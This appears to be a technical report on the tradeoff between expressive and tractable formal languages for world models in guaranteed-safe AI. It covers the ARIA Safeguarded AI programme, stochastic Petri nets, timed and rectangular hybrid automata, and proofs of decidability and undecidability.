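# Expressiveness versus tractable proof in choosing a formal language for world models

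## What a formal world model must do

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as its designers intend. Engineers have applied it to aircraft controllers, railway systems and operating-system kernels. The proof applies directly only to a mathematical description of the system, and somebody has to choose a language for that description. A more expressive language can describe more of the world, but proofs in it are harder to find. Some languages are so expressive that no algorithm can settle every question posed in them. The choice of language matters for AI safety because several research programmes aim to require a proof of safety before a powerful AI system may act on the world.

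In this field, a world model is a mathematical description of how a system and its environment can evolve, including the effects of the system's actions. The formalism, or modelling language, defines the syntax of this description and its exact meaning. In machine learning, "world model" instead means the internal representation that a network learns in order to predict what comes next. A safety argument needs a model that includes operating assumptions, causal dependencies and bounds on uncertainty. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that learned representations often leave these outside the model.

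### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals with three parts: a world model; a safety specification, which formally states which behaviours of the world model are acceptable; and a verifier, which establishes that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. In one example, a machine synthesises DNA to order. The specification requires the machine to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens or toxins, and the world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The verifier must show, for each sequence, that the risk stays below a set bound.

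The formal definition starts with a set S of world states, a set A of actions and a set O of observations. A policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the AI system's next action. A world model m maps a state and an action to a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation. A specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and a verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result lies in a range that people have declared permissible. The definition does not refer to the AI system's internals, so π may be an opaque neural network.

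A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true of the model. For example, a sound upper bound on the probability of harm is never lower than the real probability in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing, up to sound bounds at level 9 and proofs short enough for people to read at level 10. They consider a guarantee strong from level 8 up.

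Some useful properties can be proved without a world model. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at the British public research funder ARIA, gives the example of adversarial robustness, which roughly means that small malicious changes to an input do not change the output. This property involves only inputs and outputs, so one can prove it by studying the network alone. Physical safety also depends on what happens after the output. Whether an instruction to a drug pump harms the patient depends on the pump, the drug and the patient, so a proof that it does no harm needs premises about all three.

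Testing does not remove the need for premises. One bad run is good evidence that a system is unsafe, but Platzer (2012) observes in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* that most systems of interest have enormous or infinite state spaces, and no finite set of tests covers the situations nobody tried.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues place ways of obtaining a world model on a scale, ordered by how much safety each would give if it worked:

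- **Level 0:** no world model; the assumptions about the world sit implicitly in the training data and the code.
- **Level 1:** a trained simulator that works as a black box.
- **Level 2:** a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature.
- **Level 3:** one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted by a machine, that human experts have audited in full.
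- **Level 4:** models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics, which means roughly that they leave out no relevant behaviour that physics allows.
- **Level 5:** again no world model, this time because the specification holds in every possible world.

A causal model differs from a black-box simulator more than it may appear to, because it contains equations that specify which variables determine which others. One can therefore change a variable and compute what follows. Zou's example is a driving system whose predictor has learned that poor visibility goes with collisions. The safety engineer wants to know how the collision risk changes when visibility itself gets worse or a sensor degrades, and may not be able to work that out from a learned correlation.

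Level 4 is very ambitious. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to require immense computation, and say that even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable models along the same range, from probabilistic causal models to sound abstractions of physical laws, and describes them as still challenging to construct. Level 5 avoids the modelling problem but is presumably of little use for physical harm, since hardly any claim about injury is true in all conceivable worlds.

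A single system can combine rigorous models of its own sensors with looser models of the people around it. The model only has to cover the effects that bear on the specification, in enough detail to state that specification. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract set of states can make verification more tractable but predictions less accurate. The rest of this report is about that tradeoff.

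### Four kinds of change

Formalisms differ mainly in the kinds of change they can express. A water tank on the roof of a house illustrates the four kinds that matter.

*Discrete* change happens in steps, such as a float switch turning the pump from on to off. *Continuous* change follows a differential equation. While the pump runs, the water level h obeys dh/dt = (inflow − outflow) / area. *Random* change has known odds, as when the switch sticks once in a hundred uses. *Nondeterministic* change has a known range of possibilities but no stated odds. For example, the household may draw anything between zero and ten litres a minute.

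A hybrid system combines discrete and continuous behavior, and a stochastic hybrid system, such as the tank, also includes randomness.

Nondeterminism and probability have different sources, so a guessed probability is a poor substitute for a nondeterministic choice. *Demonic variance and a non-determinism score for Markov decision processes* (Piribauer, 2024) attributes nondeterminism to unknown operating environments, users and concurrent processes, and probability to deliberate randomisation or measured failure rates. Its models are Markov decision processes (MDPs), which consist of states, actions and transition probabilities. A *scheduler* is a rule that settles every nondeterministic choice, so fixing a scheduler leaves only probability.

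In one of his examples, a network node processes a message after an initial choice among three actions. The expected processing time is 1 under one action, 3 under another, and between 1 and 3 under any scheduler. The system therefore has no single expected time, and a guarantee that covers every scheduler has to use the maximum, 3. A modeller who replaced the choice with a fair coin flip between those two actions would get 2, which is too low for a node that always takes the slower action.

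Dalrymple's more basic argument for keeping nondeterminism is that not every space of possibilities comes with a probability measure, or even with a natural way to define a uniform one. Nondeterminism also helps in practice, because Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. A nondeterministic model can instead list what a person might do, and the verifier must then check the specification against every item on the list. The drawback is that the system may have to be very cautious, since a proof that covers everything a pedestrian could conceivably do may exist only for a car that barely moves.

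The two kinds of uncertainty can also occur together. Suppose the engineer knows only that the switch sticks with a probability between 0.5% and 2%. Badings (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, calls ordinary chance aleatoric uncertainty and ignorance of the probabilities epistemic uncertainty, and argues that standard MDPs capture the first well but do not account robustly for the second. The world model defined above therefore returns a set of distributions. A set with one distribution expresses plain probability, and a set of distributions that each make one outcome certain expresses plain nondeterminism. The sticking switch needs a set with one distribution for each probability between 0.5% and 2%.

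### Proof by exploring every state

A simpler model of the tank has three states: low, high and overflowing. The controller runs the pump when the water is low and stops it when the water is high. When the tank is low, the next state can be low or high. When it is high, the pump is off, so the next state can be high or low, depending on how much water the household uses. The specification is "always not overflowing", a statement in temporal logic, which is used to reason about what happens over time.

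The proof is a search that starts with the set of possible initial states, {low}. It first adds every state that one step can reach, which gives {low, high}. Repeating this adds nothing new, because the steps from high lead to high and low, and the search stops. Overflowing is not in the set, so no run of any length reaches it, whatever the household does.

The set {low, high} is an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. It is also a certificate, because a sceptic can confirm it by checking four transitions without repeating the search. If an engineer lets the pump run in the high state too, the search reaches overflowing in its second round, and the path low, high, overflowing is a counterexample showing how the failure occurs.

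Model checking is the automatic version of this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification for AI agents, describes the standard form, in which the model is a finite graph of states, each labelled with the facts true in it, such as whether an agent has exposed personal data. For more complicated temporal properties, the model checker builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the specification, combines it with the model, and searches for a run that both allow.

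With probabilities, the answer becomes a number. Suppose that when the tank is high and the household draws no water, a stuck switch makes the tank overflow with probability 0.01 per step, and otherwise the tank stays high. If the household draws water, the tank returns to low. A household that draws water at every opportunity never has an overflow. A household that goes on holiday with the tank high has an overflow within 100 steps with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The model allows both households, so 63% is the lowest upper bound on the overflow probability that a sound verifier can report for those 100 steps.

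### Decidable, tractable, or neither

Three states are easy to search, but ten independent tanks have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states, and twenty have about 3.5 billion, although the written description only doubles in length from ten tanks to twenty. If the water level is a real number instead of a label, there are infinitely many states and the search may never stop. Platzer notes that this is generally true of hybrid systems, even very simple classes of them.

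A class of questions is *decidable* if some algorithm always halts with the right yes or no for every question in the class, and *undecidable* if no such algorithm exists. Decidable classes differ in price, and theorists sort them by how the price grows with the length of the input:

- **P:** the running time grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n² or n³.
- **PSPACE:** the memory grows no faster than some polynomial, with no limit on time.
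- **EXPTIME:** the running time grows no faster than 2 raised to some polynomial.

Each class contains the one before it. A program that runs for polynomial time can use only a polynomial amount of memory, and a program with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many configurations, so it must finish within exponential time or loop forever. EXPTIME is known to be strictly larger than P. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is also larger than P, but this is an open problem. Undecidable questions are outside all three classes. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

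The difficulty of checking a model depends on how the model is written and what question is asked. Deciding whether a bad state is reachable is in P if the input lists every state, but PSPACE-complete if the input is a compact description like the one for twenty tanks. Piribauer computes the maximal variance of an outcome in polynomial time when the outcome depends only on where a run ends, but his method for rewards that add up along the way takes exponential time.

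All of these are worst-case results, and people often read too much into them. A lower bound means that every algorithm for the class is slow on some inputs, but an engineer can't infer from it whether her power grid is one of them. Undecidability is also a property of classes. For one fixed model and one fixed specification, the answer is either yes or no, so a program that prints the right answer certainly exists, but we may not know which program it is. Membership in P does not by itself make a problem feasible either, since an algorithm that needs n⁶ steps would take 10³⁶ of them on an input of length one million. *Tractable* is therefore a looser and more practical word for questions that one can settle on models of useful size with the time and memory available.

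### Three demands and seven answers

A formal language for world models has to describe enough of reality to state the harms in question, permit proof, and be readable by people, because a proof is only as good as the model they approved. Dalrymple asked in 2024 for a language "both human-understandable and amenable to formal methods". *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 version of the same programme's thesis, keeps all three requirements. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions that humans audit, as machines take over the search for proofs.

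The tank example shows how these demands conflict. Anyone can read the three-state model, and the proof takes a minute, but the model cannot express how fast the water rises. The differential equation can express that rate, but it cannot be checked by exhaustive search.

Researchers have responded in seven main ways, and many projects mix them. ARIA's programme is trying to build one rich language that can host differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets and other existing formalisms. Other researchers restrict the language until algorithms can decide the questions that matter in it. Interactive proof keeps a rich language and lets a person supply the steps that automation misses. Abstraction replaces the detailed model with a simpler one that covers all its relevant behaviour. Another option is to keep the detail and accept a weaker guarantee, such as a bound on the probability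 of failure or an estimate that improves with more computation. Layered designs use different models for different jobs, such as a coarse one to compute decisions and a finer one to check them. Some researchers would choose the language mainly for its readers, so that people who know the power grid or hospital being modelled can tell when the model is wrong.

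## The case for one rich language

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software monitors or controls, such as a power grid or a chemical plant. People who favour one rich modelling language for such systems argue that many failures come from the interaction of physics, software and chance. An engineer who models each in a separate language can easily miss these failures.

In a note published by the research lab Ink & Switch, the software company HASH describes a supplier that keeps a customer's tank stocked with liquid nitrogen. The tank loses nitrogen when the customer draws it and when heat leaking through the walls boils some of it off. Suppose the supplier sends 12 units after every 8 units the customer draws. If enough nitrogen boils off, the tank may run dry when the customer has drawn only 7 units since the last order. The customer then can't draw the eighth unit, so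 no order goes out and the production line never restarts. A model can show this failure only if it includes both the ordering software and the boil-off.

Similar interactions occur between whole domains. Dalrymple gives the examples of a lockdown that changes demand on the power grid and vaccine research that changes the course of an epidemic. If an analyst ran the epidemic model first and passed only its average forecast to the grid model, the grid model would not capture that demand is most unusual in the same weeks that the most engineers are off sick, and it may take both to cause a blackout. Calculating the probability of both together requires the two models to share a state and a clock. If an AI system controls part of the grid, a proof that it does no harm must also cover the causal paths between the models.

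Ammann argues against picking the best existing language, because hard-coding any single one would limit the possible applications too early. He wants a common substrate in which modellers can express and combine many languages. Dalrymple (2024), in *Programme Discussion Report*, judges that current languages for digital twins (simulated copies of physical systems) cannot adequately express probabilistic models, and are even further from expressing proofs that a neural network controls such a system safely.

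A rich language also need not make every model hard to verify, because a feature adds difficulty only to the models that use it. If a modeller uses only the language's discrete features, the tools for finite models still work on the result.

### What the language would have to express

Dalrymple wants to drop the assumption that a state space is finite, discrete or even finite-dimensional. Describing a water level takes one real number, but describing the temperature at every point in a tank's wall takes infinitely many. His only restriction is that the space be *σ-compact*, which means that countably many compact pieces cover it. A set of real numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its own edges. The real line is σ-compact because the intervals from −n to n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, are compact and together cover it. Ordinary space of any finite dimension is also σ-compact, as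 are some infinite-dimensional spaces.

He also wants probability and nondeterminism in one *monad*, roughly a rule for chaining uncertain steps so that the whole sequence also counts as one uncertain step. But the order of the steps can matter. Suppose one component of a model flips a fair coin, and a second, unconnected component picks heads or tails nondeterministically. If the rule processes the pick first, the two match with probability exactly 1/2. If it processes the coin first, the pick may depend on the result, so the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1. People who assemble large models from separate parts need a *commutative* monad, one for which the order of unconnected parts makes no difference. The combinations cited in Dalrymple's thesis are not commutative, but according to his discussion report, researchers around the programme had found a commutative one by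 March 2024.

### A gas tank, one feature at a time

Stochastically and dynamically coloured Petri nets (SDCPNs) already cover discrete, continuous and random change together, and ARIA's programme is building on them. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom of the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory developed SDCPNs in the early 2000s to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to observe in tests and depend on many aircraft moving continuously under the control of people and automatic systems. *Petri-nets and hybrid-state Markov processes in a power-hierarchy of dependability models* (Everdij and Blom, 2003) began with nets whose continuous motion had no noise, and Everdij and Blom added noise later.

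An ordinary Petri net is a diagram of *places*, drawn as circles, and *transitions*, drawn as boxes, with arrows between them. Places hold *tokens*, and the number of tokens in each place is the state of the system. A transition can fire when its input places hold enough tokens. When it fires, it removes tokens from those places and adds tokens to its output places.

The Ink & Switch note first models a single nitrogen tank in this way, with a more sensible ordering rule. The tank has room for 54 units and starts with 42, each represented by a token. When the level falls to 15, the supplier orders a load of 12. There is one tanker, at most two loads can be on order at once, and the tanker unloads only if the tank has room. A relief valve opens if the tank is full.

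The tank has only 55 possible levels, and the orders and tanker can be arranged in a limited number of ways, so a computer can list every state that the net can reach. None of these states has a full tank. This follows from an invariant on the level plus 12 for every load on order. This sum starts at 42. Drawing and boil-off lower it, and a delivery leaves it unchanged, because 12 units move from "on order" to "in the tank". Only a new order raises it. The supplier orders at a level of 15 or less and never has more than two loads on order, so just after an order the sum is at most 15 + 24 = 39. The sum therefore never exceeds 42, and neither does the level, whatever the sequence of events.

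The same search provides little information about stockouts. The net doesn't model time, so the customer may draw all 42 units before the tanker sets off. The search correctly shows that the tank can run dry, but the supplier wants to know how often this will happen.

Under *random firing*, each transition that can fire gets a random delay, and the one with the shortest delay fires first. If the delay is exponentially distributed with rate λ per hour, it averages 1/λ hours. When the tank is half full and a tanker is on its way, the customer draws a unit at rate 0.80, a unit boils off at rate 0.16, and the tanker arrives at rate 1/6, or about 0.17. The chance that a draw comes next is 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.16 + 0.17), or about 71%.

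The note then adds a second customer who shares the tanker. Suppose the first customer's tank reaches its reorder level, now 16 units, just after the tanker has left for the second customer. The wait may be 19 hours: 9 for that delivery, 4 for the drive home and 6 for the new journey. At the average rate of loss, 16 units last about 17 hours, so the tank could run out before the tanker arrives. The model can now estimate how often this happens and what a second tanker would be worth.

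The proof about overfilling still holds with this addition, because delays only select among sequences of events that the untimed net already allowed. But an exponential delay has no maximum, so nobody can prove that a stockout never occurs, only that it is improbable. As long as the states are finite and the delays exponential, the net is equivalent to a continuous-time Markov chain, as Everdij and Blom recount, and standard numerical methods can compute the probability of a stockout. Exponential delays are somewhat unrealistic, however, because they make a journey that averages six hours take less than half an hour about 8% of the time.

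*Colour* is data that a token carries. In the third version, each tanker token records which gas the tanker holds. A *guard*, a condition on that data, stops a nitrogen tanker from going to an oxygen customer. The supplier can now ask whether the mix of tankers matters more than their number. In the note's example, two of the three tankers carry nitrogen, and converting one of them to oxygen can eliminate oxygen stockouts.

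The state space is still finite with two kinds of gas, but it grows quickly as more data is added. HASH also models a fleet of eight trucks whose tokens carry 19 fields each. Even if every field had only two values, the fleet would have 2¹⁵², or about 6 × 10⁴⁵, combinations, which is finite but far too many to search exhaustively in practice.

*Differential equations* let a token's data change while the token stays where it is. In the fourth version, a single token holds the level and the pressure as real numbers. Boiled-off gas collects above the liquid, and the pressure rises faster in a fuller tank because the gas has less space. When the pressure reaches 8, the valve opens and 0.4 units of liquid escape as gas. If the tank is still nearly full, the pressure climbs back and the valve opens again. The supplier can now weigh the cost of stockouts against the cost of vented gas. Each tanker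 also carries a countdown of its remaining hours, which makes journeys more realistic.

This version also overturns an earlier result. Exhaustive search proves that the valve never opens in the plain net. In the richer model, pressure can open it repeatedly in a tank that is not full. The proof was correct, but the plain net did not include pressure. This is probably the best argument in the example for an expressive language, because the poorer one left the supplier with a proof of the wrong answer about venting rather than with no answer.

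A richer language gives up this search. According to the note, checks of this kind need a finite state space and no longer apply directly once tokens carry real-valued data. Extending formal guarantees to continuous and random dynamics is, in its words, "an open research problem". For hybrid systems in general, no algorithm can decide every reachability question. Some individual proofs carry over. The invariant above never relied on whole numbers, so under the same ordering rule it would also bound a real-valued level. But someone had to find that invariant, and there is no guarantee that anyone will find one for a harder property.

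*Noise* is the last feature. A token's data x then follows

dx = f(x) dt + σ(x) dB

where f gives the trend, B is Brownian motion (continuous random jitter) and σ sets the strength of the jitter. The gas model leaves noise out, so its customers draw at a constant rate and its boil-off ignores the weather. The truck model uses it for road conditions. In a third model, of a chip factory, the calibration of each processing chamber drifts at random, so two chambers in the same mechanical condition can produce different numbers of defects.

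Adding noise to a model lets a modeller test how well a maintenance policy copes with random variation. It also rules out many guarantees that something will never happen. Brownian motion, for example, has some chance, however small, of crossing any fixed threshold within an hour, so a proof about a noisy quantity can usually only bound the probability of a crossing.

### What the translation into automata provides

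An SDCPN is closely related to a *general stochastic hybrid system*, a type of automaton that Manuela Bujorianu and John Lygeros defined. The automaton has a countable set of modes, such as "engine working" and "engine failed", and in each mode the continuous variables follow a different stochastic differential equation. The system jumps to another mode at random, at a rate that may depend on the state, or whenever the variables reach a boundary. A probability distribution governs the state after the jump. Bujorianu (2005), in *Stochastic hybrid systems*, had set out to combine the tools of continuous mathematics, such as control and stability theory, with those of formal methods, such as reachability analysis and model checking.

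Everdij and Blom (2010), in *Bisimulation Relations Between Automata, Stochastic Differential Equations and Petri Nets*, explain how to translate between SDCPNs and automata. They call two models bisimilar if the models define random processes with the same probabilities. An SDCPN has a bisimilar automaton if its number of tokens stays finite and no immediate transition can fire at the start. An automaton has a bisimilar SDCPN if it has finitely many modes and its equations have unique solutions. In the title of their companion work, *Hybrid state Petri nets*, they make the stronger claim that these nets match stochastic hybrid systems in analysis power and match automata in formal verification.

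In their example, an aircraft has an engine and a navigation system, either of which can fail and recover. Until it lands, the aircraft flies normally if both work and abnormally otherwise. The modeller draws the aircraft and each system separately and then connects them. The resulting net has seven places, three for the aircraft and two for each system. The automaton has eight modes, one for each combination of engine working or not, navigation working or not, and aircraft flying or landed. With ten such systems, the net would have 23 places and the automaton 2,048 modes.

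The net is much easier to write than the automaton, but whoever verifies the automaton still has to deal with all the combinations. The translation guarantees that a probability bound proved for the automaton also holds for the net, but it does not supply the bound or make an undecidable question decidable. The paper completes the translation for the aircraft but does not verify a property of it.

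The evidence for the analysis power is better. One air traffic controller can handle 10 to 20 aircraft, and aviation planners have considered letting pilots resolve conflicts among themselves instead. Blom and his colleagues modelled this procedure as an SDCPN and used the mathematics of the equivalent forms to speed up simulation of very rare events. They found that the first designs could not safely handle more traffic than conventional control, which prompted designers to develop a more advanced concept. The rich model was clearly useful here, but the analysis relied on simulation and gave no formal proof of safety.

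Automatic model checking exists for much simpler relatives of these nets. *Fluid Survival Tool* (Postema, 2013) presents a model checker for hybrid Petri nets in which one transition has a random delay and fires once. Pilch (2016) describes earlier methods as limited to one or two such transitions, and extends the approach to a larger number that fire repeatedly. A model of the truck fleet is far more complex than the nets these methods can check.

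Jade Master's team works on the theory of SDCPNs for ARIA. In *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, she reports a first approach to model checking based on Monte Carlo methods, which estimate probabilities from random runs. HASH's modelling tool, Petrinaut, already uses this approach. The team still plans to develop a temporal logic for SDCPNs and theorems for verifying large nets piece by piece. She expects the theory to be unfinished when the programme ends in November 2027.

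SDCPNs also fall short of the language Dalrymple asked for. Each token carries finitely many numbers, and the discussion report lists an extension to infinite-dimensional states only as a topic participants raised. The lack of nondeterminism in Everdij and Blom's definition is a more serious gap for safety proofs. When two transitions become possible at the same instant and only one can fire, each has an equal probability of firing.

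Replacing an unknown choice with a coin flip can make the result look too good, as in Piribauer's network example. If a real dispatcher always serves the nearer of two waiting customers, the distant one will run out more often than the net predicts. Dalrymple's thesis lists as an open question how to give stochastic hybrid systems a meaning that includes both chance and unknown choices.

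## The case for restricted languages: mixing discrete and continuous change

In the nitrogen example, the supplier could no longer search exhaustively once the tokens carried real numbers. Many verification researchers would rather give up some detail to keep exhaustive search. They want to use the most expressive language in which an algorithm can still settle questions about the model, and since about 1990 they have worked out fairly precisely how expressive that language can be.

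Their first argument is that an engineer can't tell from an unfinished search whether a hybrid model is safe. The kind of search that worked for the three-state tank eventually finds the failure if the model is unsafe, but it may go on adding states forever if the model is safe. Even after a week, the search might be a few rounds away from finding a failure. If the model belongs to a decidable class, she can instead use an algorithm that always ends with a proof or a counterexample. A person may still prove a particular model safe when no algorithm covers its class, but nobody can promise this in advance.

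### Hybrid automata

Most of the results concern *hybrid automata*. *Model Checking for Rectangular Hybrid Systems* (2022) describes a hybrid automaton as a finite state machine extended with real-valued variables that evolve continuously over time. For the water tank on the roof, its parts are:

- **Locations:** a finite set of discrete states, here "pumping" and "idle".
- **Variables:** a finite set of real numbers, here the water level.
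- **Flows:** a rule in each location for how the variables change, such as "the level rises by 2 centimetres a second".
- **Staying conditions:** a condition in each location that must hold while the system remains there, such as "the level is at most 40". The literature calls these invariants, which is a different use of the word from the one above.
- **Edges:** the possible jumps between locations. Each edge has a guard, which says when the system may jump, and may reset some variables to new values.
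- **Initial states:** the locations and values in which a run may begin.

A state consists of a location and a value for every variable. In a run, the system alternates between letting time pass and jumping. The classes below differ in the flows, guards and resets they allow.

### Why reachability is undecidable

The standard proof shows that a hybrid automaton can imitate a *two-counter machine*, a simple program with two counters that hold whole numbers from zero up. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one from a counter, chooses the next instruction according to whether a counter is zero, or halts the program. Two counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it halts. Suppose that for every machine we can build a hybrid automaton that reaches a certain location if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm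 for reachability would then also decide halting, so no such algorithm can exist.

In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) build this automaton from five clocks, which always rise at rate 1, and one other variable, z. This variable can rise at either of two rates, say 2 and 1. The automaton works in rounds of four time units, which one clock measures. A second clock, c, stores the first counter. When the counter is u, c equals 2^(1−u) at the start of a round, so c is 2 when u is 0, 1 when u is 1, and 1/2 when u is 2.

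Suppose the counter is three, so c reads 0.25. The automaton performs each operation as follows:

- **Keeping the value.** The automaton resets c to zero when it reaches 4. This happens after 3.75 time units, which leaves 0.25 in the round, so c ends the round at 0.25 again.
- **Subtracting one.** This doubles c and takes two rounds. In the first round, z rises at rate 2, and the automaton resets z at the same moment as c. With 0.25 time units left, z reaches 0.5. In the second round, z rises at rate 1 and takes 3.5 time units to get from 0.5 to 4. The automaton resets c at that moment. With 0.5 left in the round, c ends at 0.5, the code for two.
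- **Adding one.** This halves c by using the rates in the opposite order. At rate 1, z ends the first round at 0.25. At rate 2, it takes 3.875 time units to get from 0.25 to 8. The automaton then resets c, which ends the round at 0.125, the code for four.
- **Testing for zero.** At the start of a round, one edge has the guard "c equals 2" and another has the guard "c is at most 1".

A third clock stores the second counter in the same way. The modeller connects these fragments in program order, and the location for the halting instruction is reachable if and only if the machine halts.

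The doubling works because z keeps its value from one round to the next while its rate changes. Each decidable class below rules out this construction in some way. No variable ever exceeds 8. As Henzinger and colleagues observe, the encoding uses the density of the real numbers, not their infinite extent. A counter at 100 needs a clock reading of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, finer than any physical clock could measure. Some researchers therefore recover decidability by tolerating small errors, an approach that *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) continues.

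### Timed automata and their regions

*A theory of timed automata* (Alur and Dill, 1994) allows only clocks as continuous variables. An edge of a timed automaton may compare clocks with constants and reset clocks to zero. Clocks that the edge does not reset keep their values.

This is enough to state that a channel delivers every message three to five time units after receiving it. Delays can also overlap. If events a, b, c and d occur in that order, a timed automaton can use one clock to require that c comes within one time unit of a, and another to require that d comes more than two time units after b. But it cannot directly represent a water level, a temperature or anything else that changes at a rate other than 1. Its guards also can't add two clock readings, because that would make the class undecidable, as Alur and Dill show.

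A timed automaton still has infinitely many states, since a clock can show any real number. Alur and Dill make the search finite by grouping readings that lead to the same possible behaviour. Suppose no guard compares any clock with a number above 10. Three facts about the readings then determine which sequences of edges are possible:

- For each clock, its whole-number part, or the fact that it has passed 10.
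- For each clock that has not passed 10, whether it shows an exact whole number.
- The order of the clocks' fractional parts, because the clock with the largest fraction will be the first to reach its next whole number.

Two sets of readings that agree on all three belong to the same *region*. For example, x = 0.3 and y = 0.7 are in the same region as x = 0.1 and y = 0.2. In both cases, y will reach 1 first. If the automaton can take an edge from one set of readings in a region, it can take the same edge from any other set in that region, perhaps after a slightly different delay. We can therefore treat each pair of a location and a region as one state of a finite graph and use the same search as for the three-state tank.

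The remaining problem is the number of regions. A clock with largest constant c has 2c + 2 possible positions: c + 1 whole numbers, c gaps between them, and "above c". There are n! ways to order the fractional parts of n clocks, and at most 2ⁿ ways to mark which of them are equal. The number of regions per location is therefore at most

n! × 2ⁿ × ∏(2c + 2)

where the product runs over the clocks. If every clock has largest constant 10, each contributes a factor of 22:

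| Clocks | n! | 2ⁿ | 22ⁿ | Most regions per location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 44 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 484 | 3,872 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 10,648 | 511,104 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 234,256 | 89,954,304 |

Adding a fourth clock multiplies the bound by 4 × 2 × 22 = 176. The construction also needs whole-number constants, so a modeller who wants times precise to a tenth of a second must multiply every constant by ten. For three clocks, this raises the bound from about half a million to about 396 million.

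The bound can be much larger than the actual number of regions, however. For two clocks with largest constants 2 and 1, the formula allows 192 regions, but Alur and Dill's drawing shows only 28. An algorithm can also follow one path at a time, storing only the current region instead of the whole graph, which puts the problem in PSPACE. Alur and Dill prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, even if time advances only in whole units. Replacing real-valued time with ticks therefore does not avoid the worst case.

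### Rates that vary within bounds

A real pump doesn't fill a tank at a perfectly constant rate. In a *rectangular automaton*, each variable may change at any rate between two constants, and these constants can differ between locations. In one of Henzinger and colleagues' examples, the water level rises by 1 to 3 centimetres a second when a valve is in one position and falls by 2 to 4 when it is in the other.

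Reachability is undecidable for rectangular automata in general, because the two-counter construction is itself a rectangular automaton, with a rate of exactly 2 treated as a range from 2 to 2. Henzinger and Raskin (2000) consider this the result that best shows the field's essential limitations. Henzinger and colleagues recover decidability with two restrictions. No guard may compare variables that have different ranges of rates. The automaton must also be *initialized*, meaning that any edge that changes a variable's range of rates must also reset that variable to a value in a fixed interval.

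The proof converts such an automaton into a timed automaton. It replaces each variable with two, which track the lowest and highest values the original could have. If the level starts at 10 centimetres and rises for three seconds at 1 to 3 centimetres a second, the two variables are 13 and 19. If the system then takes an edge with the guard "at least 15", the lower one increases to 15.

Each new variable has one exact rate in every location. A change of units turns every nonzero rate into 1. A variable with rate zero holds one of finitely many constants, because the automaton gave it a new value when its rate became zero, so the location can record that value. The remaining variables are clocks. The full conversion turns n variables into 2n + 1 clocks. The problem is still PSPACE-complete, but the table above suggests how much harder doubling the number of clocks can make it. Henzinger and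 colleagues therefore also give a way to prepare the automaton so that a direct search always stops, which takes little computation and adds no variables.

How much precision a modeller loses through initialization depends on what triggers the jump. If a float switch stops the pump at exactly 40 centimetres, the edge can reset the level to 40 without losing any precision. If a timer stops the pump when the level may be anywhere from 13 to 19 centimetres, the edge must reset the level to an arbitrary value in that interval, regardless of the old level. The model therefore includes runs in which the water rises instantly from 13 to 19. A safety proof for this model still holds for the real tank, but some true claims about the tank will be false in the model.

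Henzinger and colleagues show that very small additions make reachability undecidable again:

- **One stopwatch.** A stopwatch runs at rate 1 or stands still, and keeps its reading when it stops. Engineers need one to state, for example, that a relief valve is open for at most ten minutes in total. Any other pair of different rates has the same effect.
- **Copying.** The class also becomes undecidable if edges can copy one variable's value to another and a single variable has a constant rate other than 1.
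- **Comparing.** A guard such as "x is at most y" does the same if one variable runs at a constant rate other than 1. If all the variables are clocks, such comparisons are harmless.
- **Linking rates.** So does a rule such as "y always rises at least as fast as x", even if it never changes.

The boundary between decidable and undecidable classes has barely changed since. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still lists timed automata and initialized rectangular automata as decidable, and timed automata with a single stopwatch as undecidable.

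Reachability can become decidable if we ask only what can happen before a deadline. The construction above takes at least four time units per round, so a deadline limits how many instructions it can carry out. According to *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011), reachability before a deadline is decidable for rectangular automata with only positive rates and no comparisons between variables, even if they are not initialized. With both positive and negative rates, the question is undecidable even for a deadline of one time unit. The automaton in that proof runs each step of the two-counter machine faster than the last, so any number of steps fits before the deadline.

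### Two dimensions and three

Reachability can be undecidable even in systems without jumps, resets or unknown choices. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli study such systems in *On the Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives*. The modeller divides space into finitely many regions with flat sides and assigns each a constant direction and speed. A point moves in a straight line until it reaches a boundary, where it turns. The reachability question is whether some path from one flat-sided set reaches another.

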